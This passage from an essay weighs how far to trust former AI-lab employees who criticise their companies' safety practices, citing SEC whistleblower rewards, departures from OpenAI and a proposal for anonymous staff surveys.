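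The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share markets, can reward people whose information leads to penalties above $1 million with between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. The reward makes it easier to risk a career, but it also gives an informant a direct interest in a finding against the company. Investigators can accept this conflict of interest because they check the documents before they impose a penalty.

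### Reasons to doubt people who leave

A company can fairly say that employees who resign in protest are an unusual group. Some have lost an argument or a promotion. Leike had led a team that felt badly short of resources, and the three researchers dismissed in 2026 were defending their own reputations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 for what it called leaking, says the company warned him for sending its board a memo on security against Chinese spies. He says it also questioned him about his team's loyalty. Mowshowitz retells this account in *OpenAI #8* and finds it alarming, but it comes from Aschenbrenner himself.

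Criticism can also start a career. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund that bets on AI. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* made him much better known than he had been at OpenAI. His reputation now depends partly on people taking rapid AI progress seriously, more than it did when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement in 2024. His refusal is evidence of what he believed then, but it isn't evidence for everything he has published since. In November 2025 he said that his median estimate for AGI had moved into the 2030s, later than the scenario suggested.

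Employees see only part of a company. A pretraining researcher may know how fast models are improving but very little about the security team's plans, and the reverse may be true of a governance researcher. Someone who leaves after four months has missed most of the arguments that led to current policy.

These doubts matter less when others can check the claim. The people who complained about OpenAI's exit papers had an obvious grievance, but within days the documents showed they were right. Claims that a company's leaders are reckless, or that AI may kill everyone by 2030, are harder to check, so it would help to know whether colleagues who stayed would say the same.

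The number of public resignations doesn't show how many employees think a company's safety work is reckless. If 2 per cent of its 5,000 employees think so, 100 people could resign and publish letters, and the public would reasonably conclude that dissent was widespread. If half the staff think so but want to keep their shares, the public may hear from none of them. An embedded evaluator such as METR could put the same questions to every employee anonymously and publish the totals, and employees would risk almost nothing by answering.
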